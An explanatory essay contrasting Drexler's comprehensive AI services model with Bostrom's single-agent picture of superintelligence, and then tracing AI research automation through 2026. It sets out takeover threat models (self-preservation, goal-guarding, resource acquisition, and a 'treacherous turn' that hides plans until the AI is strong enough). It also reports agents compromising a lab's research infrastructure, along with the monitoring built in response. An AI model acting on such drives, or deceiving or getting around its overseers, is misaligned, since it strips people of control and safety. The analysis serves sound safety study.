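# Comprehensive AI Services as an Alternative to a Single General AI Agent

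## Superintelligence pictured as a single agent, up to 2016

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could come to match, and then exceed, human ability in every field. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to a picture then common among people who worried about advanced AI. In that picture, one very intelligent machine pursues its own goals, improves itself, and may become too powerful to stop. In Drexler's model, many separate services together supply the same abilities. One translates, another proves theorems, another designs aircraft, and some build new services.

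The disagreement matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. If general ability can only come from a goal-directed machine, a great deal depends on giving that machine the right goals, but if it can also come from a collection of services, engineers have other means of control. Drexler wrote for readers who already knew the older picture of a single agent, and his model is hard to follow without it.

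### Good's machine that designs machines

The picture of superintelligence as a single agent goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

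In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that building one machine more intelligent than any human could lead to a series of ever more intelligent machines. The first machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it could therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same holds for each successor, so the series continues if every machine does what it is capable of. Chalmers noted that the argument assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems and that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, while Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

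Good's argument is the same whether the machine is a mind with purposes or a very good design tool. "Docile" is the only word in the passage that suggests the machine might have a will.

### Bostrom's agent

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave this picture its fullest statement in *Superintelligence* (2014), which centres on the idea of an agent. Miles Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature on the subject.

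An agent, in plain words, is a system that takes in information about the world and chooses its actions for the sake of their outcomes. Bostrom describes an ideal version. It starts with a probability for every way the world might be. When new information arrives, it drops the possibilities that the information rules out and rescales the rest. It also has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible world a number, higher for worlds that rank higher in the agent's basic preferences. To weigh up an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible world by the probability of that world if it takes the action, and adds the results:

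EU(action) = Σ P(world | action) × U(world)

The sum is the action's expected utility. The agent calculates it for every available action and takes the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an agent runs a paperclip workshop and its utility is the number of clips it makes. It can use an old machine, which has a 90 percent chance of making 50 clips, or a new one, which has a 50 percent chance of making 100. Either machine makes none if it fails. The old machine's expected utility is 0.9 × 50 = 45 and the new one's is 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the agent uses the new one. Suppose instead that filling an order for 50 clips is worth 1, failing to fill it is worth 0, and surplus clips are worth nothing. The old machine's expected utility is then 0.9 and the new one's is 0.5, so the agent uses the old one. Its choice changes because its goal has changed, even though it is as good at arithmetic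 and prediction as before.

Nobody could build the ideal agent. Bostrom points out that a screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each on or off, has more possible states than the number of computations anyone expects ever to take place in the observable universe, and a screen is a very small part of a world. He uses the ideal as a standard for judging workable approximations. Statisticians and economists have long used much the same standard, which is supported by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In Drexler's summary, the theorem shows that an agent whose choices meet certain reasonable conditions of rationality must act to maximize the expected value of some utility function.

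### Almost any goal, and much the same means

The argument that such agents are dangerous depends mostly on two claims. Bostrom set out both before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which is still the most compact statement of them.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can serve more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's deliberately silly examples, a superintelligent machine might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating pi, or making paperclips.

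One objection is that a truly intelligent being would see that a goal such as counting sand is pointless, or would grasp moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Perhaps a fully rational being would have to care about moral facts, but a machine could lack that kind of rationality and still plan well enough to be powerful. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is possible in principle. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked, and Bostrom suspects that the goal of counting sand would be easier to build in than human values.

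Orthogonality alone makes a superintelligent agent look unpredictable. The second claim, instrumental convergence, makes it partly predictable, because some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom discusses five such goals, called convergent instrumental goals.

Bostrom's list begins with self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Goal integrity follows from similar reasoning. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it. Bostrom thinks goal integrity may be more fundamental than survival, since software can copy itself and need not care which copy continues.

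Cognitive enhancement means becoming better at reasoning and deciding, which helps with most goals. Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. Resource acquisition supplies the inputs. People on Earth tend to stop accumulating resources at some point, but Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology might never stop. It could launch self-reproducing probes, and one successful launch would be enough to settle a large part of the universe.

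Even a modest goal may not stop this. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Each further check slightly raises the probability of success. If checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about, and no other action scores higher, the agent keeps checking and acquiring resources for more checks. The same would apply to the workshop agent with the order for 50 clips.

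Bostrom attaches conditions to all five. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of more intelligence of its own. An agent that has to bargain may gain by changing its goals if that makes its promises believable. Expansion may not be worthwhile where rivals of similar power already hold the resources. Stephen Omohundro, whom Bostrom credits with pioneering work on the idea in 2008, had written of "basic drives" in advanced AI. Bostrom disliked the word "drives" because people fill in tax returns without having a drive to do so. They do it because failing to would get in the way of everything else, and he thought an advanced AI would have the same sort of reason.

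### From digits of pi to a takeover

Together, the two theses imply that an agent with a harmless goal can become dangerous without hating anyone or malfunctioning. For example, an agent that wants to calculate as many decimal places of pi as possible has a reason to acquire computers, then the energy and materials to build more of them, with no natural stopping point. People are a potential threat to it because they could switch it off or rewrite its goal, and either would mean fewer digits. They also own physical resources, and their bodies are made of matter the agent could use. As long as the agent is weak, it gets the most digits by cooperating with people. If it ever expected to get more by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once.

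In the book Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous turn". A passage that circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes a version with a kinder goal, "make the project's sponsor happy". At first the AI can only do this by being useful, so it gives helpful answers and earns money, and its performance improves as it grows more capable. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. If it is not yet strong enough to get away with this, it may hide the idea until it is. Years of good behaviour in a closed test environment would then be poor evidence of safety, because a dangerous agent would have behaved just as well.

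The argument needs one more premise, since an agent with alarming plans is not much of a threat if everyone else can stop it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), in a series of posts on parts of the book, calls this premise the first mover thesis, which holds that the first superintelligence, just by being first, could gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Good's explosion makes this plausible, because a machine that is slightly ahead and improving itself may soon be very far ahead. Bostrom calls an agent a "singleton" if it has no serious rivals and can settle world policy alone. He also lists the "superpowers" that would help an AI reach that position, which include hacking and social manipulation according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*.

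Bostrom had no such machine to observe, so all of this is reasoning from a definition. He shows how a system would tend to behave if it is a sufficiently capable agent with goals that reach into the future, and he is open about these conditions. His argument does not establish how many advanced AI systems would meet them.

### A program that translates

The AI in use in 2014 did not fit the picture of a single agent, as Bostrom acknowledges. His opening chapter covers spam filters, speech recognition, route planners and machine translation, and calls essentially all AI systems of the time narrow, meaning that each had only a small range of abilities.

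Drexler's favourite example is translation. In 2016 Google's researchers described a neural network that translates text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions of numerical settings until its outputs match examples. The researchers trained theirs on tens of millions of pairs of sentences, each pair with the same meaning in two languages. When someone types in a sentence, the network converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, converts those numbers into a sentence in the other language, and returns the result, which ends the task. In a programmer's notation the system is a function of type *string → string*, meaning that it takes in text and returns text.

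The pi-calculating agent ranks possible futures of the world and picks actions to bring about the highest-ranked ones, whereas the translation program has no such ranking. It turns one piece of text into another, and what the reader then does with the translation plays no part in producing it. Drexler adds that a better translator would need broad knowledge of the world, from sport to psychology to chemistry, because people write about all of these. In principle that knowledge could be superhuman, and the program's task would still be to translate text.

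Drexler calls a task of this kind a service, which he defines as a task performed for a client, either a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for instance, the part that recognizes pedestrians serves the part that plans the route. If a machine acts for no client, Drexler accepts that goals and utility functions are the better way to describe it. Agents can also provide services, since a system that drives a car to an address performs a service by acting in the world. Translation is also a *bounded* task, which means that it has limits on its scope, duration, use of resources and intended effects.

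These distinctions give Drexler separate terms for things that people tend to conflate under the word "superintelligence". Performance is "superintelligent-level" if it is far better than that of the best humans at the task, whatever kind of system delivers it. An "AGI agent" (artificial general intelligence agent) is a single system with broad abilities that pursues its own goals in the world and improves itself. The pi calculator is an AGI agent, while a superhuman translator would perform at a superintelligent level without being one.

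### Drexler and the 2019 report

Drexler, born in 1955, first became known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom with tiny machines. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to a wide public, and in 1991 he received a doctorate on the subject from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where his supervisor was Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Drexler knew the takeover argument from those years. He recalls a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky remarked that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery.

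Drexler explains in the preface that he wrote because of a widening gap between models of advanced AI, which still equated it with powerful agents, and the technology itself, which was growing into a set of capabilities in which agency was optional. In 2015 he had already written about limiting what an AI system can do by limiting what it knows. From December 2016 to November 2018 he shared a series of Google Docs, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, and in 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute published them together as a technical report. The institute, which Bostrom still directed, thus published the most extended alternative to his picture of superintelligence.

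The report has forty numbered sections, which overlap a good deal. Many have a full sentence as a title, such as "AGI agents offer no compelling value". Drexler apologizes for making little effort to credit earlier work and for terminology that changed as he wrote and that he only partly standardized. He also assumes that readers know what safety researchers were worried about between 2016 and 2018. Several sections discuss *Superintelligence* directly and cite it by page.

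## General intelligence as a growing set of services (2019)

Good and Bostrom defined superintelligence by what a single machine can do, while Drexler begins with how new abilities arise. People gain abilities by learning, which happens within the person, so it seems natural to treat general intelligence as a property of the person who has it. Computers gain an ability when someone writes or trains another program. If a program builds a translator, computers can now translate, but the program that built it may be unchanged.

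Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. In AI that works for people, each ability is a possible service, so a service that builds other services makes the system general. CAIS is a set of services that together cover, or can be extended to cover, every task, including building new services.

According to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarized the report in early 2019, the set grows when a task arrives that no existing service can do. The service-building service then trains a new system for the task or assembles one from existing services. No single service has to be general, and the service-building service need not be able to do the task itself. In Shah's example, it could not edit a genome but could create a service that learns how.

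Drexler divides the service that builds new services into parts, including services that interpret a client's request, ask for clarification, propose a design, build it, test it, criticize it and upgrade it after release. Each would call on narrower services. Drexler argues that building a builder is one more service, so the regress of builders needing builders is "loopy, not infinite".

The report often calls the services "asymptotically comprehensive". In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler admitted that he was probably abusing the word "asymptotic". He meant that the range of tasks and the level of skill keep rising towards any limit one could name. At any given time, there would still be tasks that no service performs.

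### Minds as one kind of intelligent system

Bostrom warned against imagining a superintelligent machine as a clever human, since human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler argues that minds are themselves a tiny cluster in the space of possible intelligent systems. The ideal agent of decision theory has no human feelings or limits, but it still does a mind's job of guiding one individual's decisions.

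He thinks several assumptions about advanced AI come from biology in this way. People assume an AI will be an individual, learn from its own experience, develop by changing itself, exist continuously and pursue goals in the world. Animals had to be like this to survive and reproduce. Engineers can instead start a program when a client needs it, stop it when the task is done, and copy its skills by copying a file.

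This shows that the assumptions are optional, but it is less clear whether developers will drop them. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, points out that the only example of general intelligence so far is humans, who are individuals with open-ended goals. If AI progress comes mostly from large, partly random searches like evolution, Ngo thinks it reasonable to expect a similar result. Drexler's comparison is stronger if engineers understand and choose the structure of what they build.

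### Learning and competence

A child seems intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert for solving hard problems. Drexler argues that definitions of superintelligence since Good's have conflated learning with problem-solving ability. If a drug stopped an expert engineer from forming long-term memories, the engineer could still produce a brilliant design, and nobody would call that unintelligent.

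AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a program tries out actions, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make actions that earn a numerical reward more likely. When training ends, developers can release the program without the algorithm. The program then performs the task with no reward and no further learning. Each released version can be fixed, so engineers can test the exact version that will run before anyone relies on it.

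The distinction also applies to the idea of an AI that can do everything. Drexler finds it plausible that someone will invent a fully general learning algorithm. Such an algorithm could acquire any competence, but it would have none until someone trained it, and time, data and computing power are limited. In the London talk he asked what the reward would be for a single system learning organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. He thought of these as many tasks, each with its own training.

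In the services model, building a system is separate from using it. An online translator does not need the machinery that builds translators, and the builders can use far more computing power than any one translation would justify. An AGI agent, by contrast, is both the machinery and its product. Drexler grants that people may call it "self-modification" when a program's new version automatically replaces the old one, but he thinks developers will usually do better to collect data from many copies, build the new version centrally, test it and then send it out.

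Shah objected that this overlooks the case that worries safety researchers, a system that learns or plans while in use. Even if a trained network's weights stay fixed, it might write notes to an external memory and use them to plan. Ngo similarly argued that a system that picked up new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient, because its developers wouldn't have to retrain it, but it would look much more like the familiar general agent than like a service.

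Drexler accepts that one system can both learn and act. He claims only that it doesn't have to, and that separating the two can work better. One control he lists for developers is restarting a system from a saved state, which limits what the system retains. This partly answers Shah's objection. It also means that a fixed network is not enough by itself, because developers have to control the memory around it too.

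### Pooled experience

Drexler expects central learning to win mainly because its advantages grow with the number of copies. If N copies of a system do similar work and send back what they encounter, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one copy would need. The developer trains the next version once, so each copy's share of the training cost is also 1/N.

His example is the self-driving car. Tesla was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If training requires a million hours of driving and each car is driven two hours a day, a single car would take about 1,370 years, while 100,000 cars would take five days. If training cost $50 million, each car's share would be $500.

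The same reasoning applies to mistakes. Suppose a fault makes the cars in a fleet of N misread a flooded road, and engineers correct it throughout the fleet as soon as one car encounters it. Any particular car then has at most a 1/N chance of being that car. Sharing also makes human advice more practical. Supervising one car through every situation that was new to it would take too much work, but a fleet needs advice on each situation only once.

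These figures depend on the copies meeting similar conditions, and they measure experience, not skill. A system learns little more from a thousand recordings of the same empty motorway than from one. The argument is still a good one against the idea of a machine that learns alone, as a person does, but not against general agents. Drexler's own example, the self-driving car, is an agent, and the owner of 100,000 copies of a general agent could pool their experience too.

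### Tiling the space of tasks

A large collection of services is of little use without a way to find the right one. Drexler suggests picturing every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles marks a service nobody has built yet.

Developers could implement this idea by training a system to convert each task and each service into a vector (a list of numbers) in the same space. The numbers might reflect whether the task involves vision or language, what type of output the client wants, how quickly it must arrive and whether lives depend on it. When a request came in, the system would compare the request's vector with those of the services and call the service with the nearest vector.

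A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

similarity = (t₁ × s₁) + (t₂ × s₂) + …

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers per vector, but this example uses two. It has three services, A at (1, 0), B at (0.6, 0.8) and C at (0, 1), and a service must score at least 0.9 to get the job.

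| Task | A (1, 0) | B (0.6, 0.8) | C (0, 1) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 | Call B |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | 0.28 | 0.80 | Build a new service |

For the first task, B scores (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96, the highest of the three and above the threshold. The second task scores highest with C, but 0.80 is below the threshold, so the task falls into a gap. The system passes it to a service that builds services. If the new service ends up at (−0.6, 0.8), the next request of that kind will score 1 and go straight to it.

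Drexler describes the builders as a second layer of tiles beneath the first. These tiles are larger, because one builder can make many services, but slower, because the first client has to wait for data and training. A third layer, beneath the builders, consists of research and development systems that search for new designs and training methods when the ordinary builders fail.

Much of the necessary technology existed in 2019. Drexler cites a search method that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor. The Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. He also cites a translation system by Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in which one component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands.

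Finding a service that will do a job well is harder than finding a product, because a service may sit close to a task in the space and still perform it badly. Drexler proposed training the vectors on records of how well each service did each task, so that distance would predict performance. He offered this as a direction for experiments and reported no test of it. A large job may also need several services at once, and Drexler assigned coordinating services to divide such jobs before matching begins. He added that the tiles would remain a useful way to think about general ability even if engineers found a better way to match tasks with services. The systems that engineers later built for routing requests are a separate matter.

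### What is true by definition

Drexler defines the "C" in CAIS to be effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. He concludes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide a service that CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as unworkable or incoherent. He is right, but only because of how he defines the term. If a comprehensive set of services must cover every task, then no agent can do a task outside it, and this would be true even if nobody could ever build such a set.

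The word "service" causes a further difficulty. Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, which puts no limit on the task's size. Shah defines it more narrowly, as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Under Drexler's definition, an AGI agent that runs a company for its shareholders provides a service, so CAIS matches the abilities of agents partly by including them. Drexler comes close to accepting this. He says the full range of services would include building unaligned AGI agents, whose goals conflict with what people want, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

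Ngo thought that a "fuzzy notion" of service had replaced a fuzzy notion of AGI. He argued that the model requires each service to perform a specific, known task. Otherwise, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be dangerous in all the usual ways.

The narrow definition makes CAIS a claim about the world, one that could prove false. The claim is that bounded services with known tasks can together do everything an AGI agent could do, at a comparable cost, and that developers will probably reach that point before anyone builds such an agent. Drexler supports it with evidence about how developers work, which can become outdated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

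### Forecast and advice

Drexler intends the model as both a description and a recommendation. He says that developers already make separate systems to translate, recognize faces and play Go, and that the same process can continue up to superintelligent performance on every task. He also recommends guidelines that keep developers to this pattern, with some services proposing actions and others criticizing them. Drexler considers it fortunate that his recommendation matches his description, because developers will more readily adopt safety measures that do not slow them down.

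They agree only as long as the easy course is also the safe one, and Drexler does not assume that it always will be. So many people want to build AGI, he writes, that someone probably will unless others actively prevent it. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that in the future his model describes, such dangerous agents might be easy to create and perhaps impossible to avoid. The forecast therefore allows for such an agent to appear. Evidence against the forecast would be a single agent that did well across a wide range of tasks that bounded services could not manage, or could manage only at much greater cost.

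Shah read the model as mostly descriptive. Ngo partly agreed with the description, and expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He doubted that the model would still hold in the later period that worried him most, and valued it more as a research programme on whether systems made of bounded parts are safer than the alternatives.

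## Automated research as the route to recursive improvement (2019 to 2026)

Good expected an intelligence explosion once a machine could design better machines. Drexler accepts that AI could come to improve AI faster and faster, but he denies that this takes a machine that improves itself. Drexler argues that research automation, the step-by-step handover of AI research and development tasks to AI systems, leads there more directly. His argument has three steps:

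1. By hypothesis, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has yet automated are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research.

He adds that none of this requires a self-modifying agent, because the tasks of AI research are "loosely coupled". One team designs a training algorithm, another writes a benchmark, and a third designs a chip. A faster chip helps whoever trains the next network, even if the chip's designer knows nothing about networks. No task requires competence at everything, and improvement happens across the whole field.

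Drexler also argues that a self-improving machine would have to be good at AI development before it was good enough at everything else to seize power. Its developers could then use that skill to speed up their ordinary research, and would have little reason to confine it to one opaque agent.

### The part that stays slow

Anyone who doubts that AI will ever do certain human tasks can reject the first step, but Drexler was writing mainly for people worried about superintelligence, who already accepted it. The second step has a gap because AI research also takes machine time. A training run that needs a month of computing takes a month however quickly someone wrote the code.

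The conclusion is also weaker than it looks. It implies that every task can get faster, but not that they all get faster together or by the same amount, and the slow tasks hold back the rest. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project needs 100 days of sequential work and AI does 90 percent of it ten times faster, those 90 days shrink to 9 and the project takes 19 days, a 5.3-fold speedup. The work left to people still takes 10 days, so its share of the total time grows from a tenth to more than half. Even if AI did its 90 percent instantly, the speedup would be only tenfold. If AI does 99 percent of the work a hundred times faster, the project takes just under two days, a speedup of about 50-fold.

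Drexler writes that AI development could reach a pace with "no obvious limits". Under this formula, the pace is limited until automation is complete, and automating the last few percent of human work matters more than all the automation before it. But the formula assumes that people keep doing the same work. If experiments become easier to run, researchers may run ten where they would have run one, and learn more.

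### From architecture search to coding agents

In 2019, Drexler could point only to narrow forms of automation. Hyperparameter search programs tried out settings for a training run, such as how much to adjust the model after each error. Architecture search programs proposed neural network designs, tested them and used the scores to propose better ones. Both kinds of program searched among options that people had laid out beforehand. Drexler expected that laying out new kinds of options and making fundamental innovations would both depend on human insight "for some time to come", but he thought that even narrow tools could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas.

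By 2026 the main tool was the coding agent, a general language model that takes a request in ordinary words, writes and runs programs, reads the results and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software as of May 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put his company's share at roughly 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

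These shares are a poor measure of speed. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, but that the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that one recent model had raised their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought the real figure was a bit lower. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggested that AI could write 90 percent of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive, because people use it to write a lot of low-value code. Writing code is also only part of the job, so by Amdahl's law, the remaining work limits the overall gain from faster coding.

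OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, agents in the company's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day. Agents wrote code, monitored training runs and fixed infrastructure faults. One team stopped holding its sessions for helping researchers with failed experiments. OpenAI judged that it now had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

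The intern still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. It also names computing power as a limit.

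### Choosing the experiments

Deciding which experiment to run is one of the harder tasks to automate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models do it by dividing the work between two AI systems. The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the problem, describes an experiment in words and draws conclusions from the results. The Coder, which is the same model in every run, writes and runs the programs, so a higher score should reflect better experiments rather than better programming.

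The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no developer can train a model on them. They published one example task that is not in the benchmark. In it, the Researcher must select training text from a large pool of raw web pages in nine languages, and the score depends on how well a small model trained on that text predicts unseen text. Each run can use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour limit.

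Twenty-four human experts worked with the same Coder under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

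This partly fills the gap in Drexler's second step. Faster programming does not shorten a training run, but a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. The gain so far is mostly in efficiency. When Jaffe and Sherburn looked only at the quality of the final result, they found a doubling every 14.6 months and no acceleration.

Every TasteVal task also comes with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1, a leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

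Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none had a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to invent something new. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, which people still make at OpenAI.

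### How much faster research has become

The best outside evidence on the combined effect is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and that its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR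 found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

According to a summary by Globaia, the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. This is close to the gradual automation Drexler described, and a doubled pace is far short of an intelligence explosion. The pace could still increase, however, because METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

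An explosion would require the process to sustain itself, with each improvement in AI speeding up research enough to bring on the next. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues to see when this would happen. The answer depends heavily on how strongly research progress responds to the quality of the researchers, which the model expresses as a number between 0.15 and 0.3. If AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself when that number is above about 0.21. If a third of spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that the TasteVal trend holds for research at full scale. But the result is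 consistent with Amdahl's law, a simpler calculation which also shows that a modest remainder of human work can make a large difference.

### General agents in place of separate tools

Drexler expected research automation to draw on diverse, specialized tools, but at OpenAI, general coding agents now contribute to every phase of research. Hyperparameter search is now one task an agent may choose to do.

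TasteVal includes a small test of whether dividing the work still helps. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all eight tasks, both as a Researcher with a separate Coder and alone in both roles. The multiplier was about the same, at 0.84 with the work divided and 0.80 without. The lone agent cost about half as much in model use, $101 a run against $190, partly because the divided version also used monitors to check the messages between Researcher and Coder. The comparison is inexact because the separate Coder ran at a lower reasoning setting. Still, a developer who divided the work this way would be paying extra for control, which Drexler had hoped the efficient design would provide at no added cost.

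General agents have largely taken the role Drexler gave to loosely coupled tools. However, they are not AGI agents in his sense, because researchers assign their tasks and people decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Improvement still happens through an organization rather than inside one self-modifying machine, which was his main point.

Drexler's argument that automated AI research would come before the skills needed for a takeover has held up less well. An architecture-search program could only improve networks, but an agent that programs well enough to do AI research may also be able to break into computers. In August 2026, 19 months before its target date for an automated AI researcher, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's own risk rules. A takeover would require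 much more than hacking, so the order Drexler described may still hold for the other skills.

### Oversight from outside the loop

Drexler separates three kinds of human involvement in AI research. Participation means doing part of the research, which can hold it up. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching what the systems do, what resources they use and what they produce, so that someone can step in. He argues that guidance and monitoring take place outside the research loop, so they need not slow it down. This is his reply to the common assumption that competition will push humans out of AI research because they are slow, and that safety will suffer.

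Drexler also thinks that basic research needs little human intervention, because its products are algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the world until somebody builds an application with them. That was a fair description of architecture search. But a coding agent does research by running programs on real computers, often with network access, so it can do damage before it produces any result.

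On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

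The new safeguards were mostly monitoring in Drexler's sense, and AI did much of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

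On 7 August, OpenAI further tightened security for Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities and required staff to run it in more secure research environments. Some other work resumed under the stronger controls, and the rest stayed paused.

These measures bring the research closer to the isolated activity that Drexler assumed. They also show that his distinction between monitoring research and delaying it holds only while the monitors find nothing wrong.

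Research as a whole probably slowed less than the two-week pause suggests. According to OpenAI, computing time for experiments with Astra fell by 59 percent in the week after the new rules for the model, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the time this freed. That supports Drexler's view that oversight need not slow research much, but it also means that restricting one model does little to slow AI development in general. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

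Drexler left open what monitors should look for and when people should step in, to be settled by later experience. Even with experience, it is hard to decide when to step in. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

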